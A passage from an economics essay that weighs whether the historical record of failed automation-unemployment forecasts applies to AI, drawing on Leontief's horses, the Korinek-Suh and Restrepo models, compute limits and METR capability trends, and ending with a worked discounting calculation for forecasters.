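Job losses that nobody forecast are harder to count. In 1989 the Bureau expected the number of travel agents to grow by more than half. George wrote that in 2000 it was easy to see that they were in trouble. The Bureau's mistake is on record only because it publishes a forecast for every sizeable occupation. Commentators who never mentioned travel agents may have been just as wrong, but they left no forecast to check.

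The timing of forecasts can also make them look worse. People worry most about machines when jobs are already scarce. Keynes wrote at the start of the Great Depression, the Triple Revolution committee when unemployment had been high for years, and Frey and Osborne while the United States was still recovering from the financial crisis. Employment usually grows after a slump, with or without automation. The Bureau says economic recovery was one reason its projection for 2014 to 2024 was too low. Its projection for 2006 to 2016, made just before the financial crisis, was too high. The Bureau expected employment to grow by 10.4 percent, but the recession kept growth far below that.

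## Whether the past record holds for AI

The last step of the argument applies the past record to AI. New work has replaced much of the work that machines took over, and forecasters have tended to leave it out, so we should discount their forecasts about AI. The size of the discount depends on why the new work went to people rather than machines, and whether AI changes that.

### The case from history

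George, whose firm stands to gain if AI companies do well, thinks anyone who expects AI to be different from past technologies needs a stronger case than "frantic handwaving". He claims that human wants have no limit, so cheaper output leads to more demand and more work. As farming shrank to about 2 percent of American jobs, farm output almost tripled and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, yet the share of Americans in work is about the same after adjusting for ageing. The agents who remain earn 99 percent of average private-sector pay, up from 87 percent.

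One of his examples is that spreadsheets led to an "explosion of bookkeepers", but his own figures show about a million fewer bookkeepers and 1.5 million more financial analysts. Those figures support his claim about total employment, but not the idea that bookkeepers' jobs were safe.

A more general problem is that these machines could do only a few kinds of work. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could become a clerk because tractors can't keep accounts. Unlimited wants help workers only while there is work that machines can't do.

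Autor and colleagues explain more carefully why new work has protected workers. Expertise earns money only if it helps to produce something that sells and few people have it. New work usually meets both conditions, at least for a while, which they say explains why it pays more. On this account, new work helps workers by creating new fields of human expertise as well as by adding jobs. If AI could learn a new skill as soon as employers wanted it, the skill would still be necessary but no longer scarce, and people would earn little from it.

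### When machines can do the new tasks

The economist Daniel Susskind accepts that technology has helped workers in the past. He said in a talk that the British economy was more than a hundred times larger than it was 300 years ago, so people who lost tasks in the old economy could find others in the new one. But he argues that people won't necessarily be the best at the new tasks. HRM Online quotes him saying that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". For example, satellite navigation makes taxi drivers better at their job, but once software drives the car, the navigation improves the software's driving instead.

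In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind calls the gradual spread of machines into human work "task encroachment". He thinks economists were wrong to set fixed limits on it, such as the line between routine tasks and those that rely on judgement. Software now diagnoses many medical conditions by searching for patterns in thousands of past cases, without copying a doctor's judgement.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain why new occupations might offer little protection from automation. They divide jobs into pieces much smaller than the tasks in official databases, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression. At this level, a new occupation is a new combination of old pieces. A prompt engineer decides what output to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things long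 before generative AI.

A machine that could do every part of human work, and combine the parts, could do a new job as soon as it appeared. Tractors and telephone switches could do only a few of the parts, so people had an advantage in most new work. We therefore can't use the history of new job titles to predict what would happen if machines became this general, but it is a better guide to AI that remains poor at some of the parts.

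### Leontief's horses

Rising output per worker does not prove that employers will keep needing workers. Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is technological unemployment inevitable*, pointed out how odd this measure looks when applied to horses and tractors. If tractors reduce a district's horses from 100 to 10 while its harvest stays at 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, even though farmers need fewer horses.

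Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief, who wrote in 1982 that "past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide" because computers were taking over mental as well as physical work. He was at least far too early. US unemployment was above 10 percent that year and has generally been much lower since.

The history of horses first supports George and then Leontief. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped more goods. Railways then destroyed long-distance coaching. Daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one in about three years. But trains also brought passengers and freight that needed local transport, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

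In 1900 a forecaster could have cited more than a century of failed predictions that machines would replace horses. Engines then improved until they could do nearly all of a horse's work. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by 1960 the country's horse population had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. If that advantage is large enough and new tasks keep appearing, employment and labour's share of income can stay stable despite rapid automation. This explains well why people have done better than horses so far, but it assumes that people will keep the advantage, which is the point in dispute.

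### What formal models say about wages

Economists have modeled economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over the least demanding first. Wages may rise forever if some human tasks are always too complex for machines, but they collapse if the complexity of human work has a limit, because machines eventually reach it.

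Wages can also collapse earlier, because workers crowd into the remaining tasks as machines take over the others. Investment in more machinery and computing power counters this by making the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
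| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Only the business-as-usual scenario resembles the past century. The other results are illustrations, since nobody knows how human tasks are distributed by complexity. In the model, a wage collapse means a worker earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. People could still have jobs, but the jobs might not pay enough to live on.

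*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI learns to do all work and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. He suggests that energy, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

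Pay then depends on how much computing power a worker saves. If it would take *c* units of computing to do her work and each unit adds *A* to output, then:

wage = *A* × *c*

Pay for supplementary work is lower still, because otherwise firms would automate it. If all work is a bottleneck and the economy has *H* such workers and *Q* units of computing, labour's share of income is:

labour share = *cH* / (*Q* + *cH*)

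Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace all human work. If computers supply another 100 units, workers receive half of all income, and if that supply grows to 900 units, workers receive a tenth. Their pay has not fallen, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of computers.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his starting point is an economy with no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do much of the work and people are well paid for the rest. His argument also weakens if workers need land or other scarce resources that the AI economy also uses. Even if total wages hold up, some workers could still lose badly, particularly if AI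 takes over tasks in sudden jumps.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply to the horse comparison is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every task, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people.

The essay on horses shows why this may not be enough. Comparative advantage determines which task a horse should do, but the work may still be worth less than the horse's keep. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre, the tractor is free for a fifth of the day and can move 10 more ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1 a day, so if the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

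AI might lower people's living costs by making goods cheaper. Tractors similarly made horses cheaper to feed, as the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but tractors still replaced them. The essay's author later acknowledged that AI could lower costs more broadly than tractors did, which weakens the comparison.

Restrepo has a different objection. Suppose computers did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. Computing power would grow every year while the number of people stayed much the same, so the human half would hold back the whole economy. Sooner or later, firms would use computers for that half as well.

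### Limited computing power

Limited computing power may protect jobs more strongly, at least for a while. If computing is scarce, firms will use it where it is worth most and pay people to do the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts global AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, the world's AI chips are equivalent to 10,000 to a million brains, far fewer than the 164 million Americans who have jobs.

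AI might still be able to replace more than a million workers, because a computer may need much less computing power for a task than a brain does. Arithmetic takes a computer very little, for example, though walking over rough ground takes a great deal. Computing capacity is also growing, and on the most favourable estimate, between seven and eight doublings would provide the equivalent of one brain for every American worker.

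The same paper extends Restrepo's model by allowing physical tasks to require much more computing than mental ones. In that case, people can keep essential physical work for a long time, and workers keep a share of national income. This result is more reassuring for plumbers than for accountants, whose work is mostly mental.

People may also have to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, because unchecked AI output can do hidden damage. Checking is the kind of scarce expertise that Autor and colleagues describe. How long it stays scarce depends on whether AI learns to check work reliably too.

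### Demand for human service

Humans might keep doing some work because customers want a person to do it. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Klein cites Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, who finds that as people get richer, they spend more on things in which human contact or social meaning matters, such as personal trainers and tutors who know their children. Imas expects this "relational sector" to expand as AI makes other things cheap. As an example, Klein notes that there are more coffee shops and baristas than ever, even though home espresso machines are now common.

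Susskind gives the example of chess, which became more popular after computers could beat every human player, because people enjoy watching other people compete. He adds that we may believe a person ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserved enough jobs for people, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything.

It is hard to say how many people such work could employ, or at what pay. Susskind doubts that most patients would insist on a human doctor if an AI were much better. Much of the new service work since 1980 has been poorly paid, and more barista jobs would add to that low-paid work. Klein himself does not rule out mass unemployment, because AI is flexible enough that it may replace people where earlier tools helped them.

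### How fast and how broadly AI is improving

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

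These are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked. METR also tested work that requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024 but warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks with answers that are hard to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when people can't easily tell which answers are correct.

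OpenAI's internal results are similarly uneven. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks in writing code to run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

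This is strong evidence that AI is learning some kinds of new work faster than any earlier machine could, but weaker evidence about nursing, selling or managing people. If the pattern lasts, people will find it hardest to keep new tasks whose results a computer can check.

AI has also spread quickly. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 percent after two years, and personal computers after three. At work, however, AI spread only about as fast as personal computers had.

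Using a tool is also different from reorganising work around it. George notes that only 5 percent of American factories powered their machines with electricity at the start of the twentieth century, and that electricity supplied almost 80 percent of manufacturing power by 1930. AI needs less new equipment in an office than electric motors did in a factory, so reorganising office work around it may not take thirty years. But telephone switching and radiology give reason to expect some delay.

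### How a forecaster could use the record

A forecaster can start from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of past displacement and reinstatement. At the rates for 1987 to 2017, machines would take over 0.70 percent of a town's work each year, and new tasks for people would add back 0.35 percent. Ignoring compounding, a town with 2,000 jobs would lose 140 jobs' worth of work in ten years and gain 70.

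If AI can do half of the new tasks as soon as they appear, people gain only 35 jobs' worth of work, a quarter of what they lost. The table repeats the calculation with the rates for 1947 to 1987. The last column applies each result to Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI will displace 15 million American workers.

| Historical rates | New tasks AI can do | Work lost | Work gained by people | Share replaced | Remaining loss from 15 million |
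|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | None | 96 | 94 | 98% | 0.3 million |
| 1947–1987 | Half | 96 | 47 | 49% | 7.7 million |
| 1987–2017 | None | 140 | 70 | 50% | 7.5 million |
| 1987–2017 | Half | 140 | 35 | 25% | 11.3 million |

Even if AI is no different from earlier machines, the past record can therefore justify reducing a forecast of job losses by almost any amount between half and nearly all. If AI can do half of the new tasks, the reduction at the more recent rates falls from half to a quarter.

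New tasks would have to appear faster if AI could do some of them. If machines remove a share *d* of work each year and AI can do a share *s* of the new tasks, the amount of work for people stays constant when new tasks appear at a rate of *d*/(1 − *s*). With *d* at 0.70 percent and *s* at a half, that rate is 1.4 percent a year, four times the recent rate. AI might speed up the creation of new tasks that much, but the record contains no example of such an increase.

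The remaining losses in the table are not forecasts of unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured demand for labour through total pay, so converting their rates into jobs is a simplification. The calculation also leaves out growth in existing kinds of work, which replaced many of the jobs lost in earlier cases. A forecaster should add that growth, but only in work that AI could not do.

The assumption that AI can do a fixed half of new tasks may also be wrong, because AI might learn all of them after a delay. At the recent rate, the town gains 7 jobs' worth of new tasks a year. If AI took three years to learn each one, people would have 21 jobs' worth at the end of the decade instead of 70, and they would have to keep learning new tasks to stay at that level.
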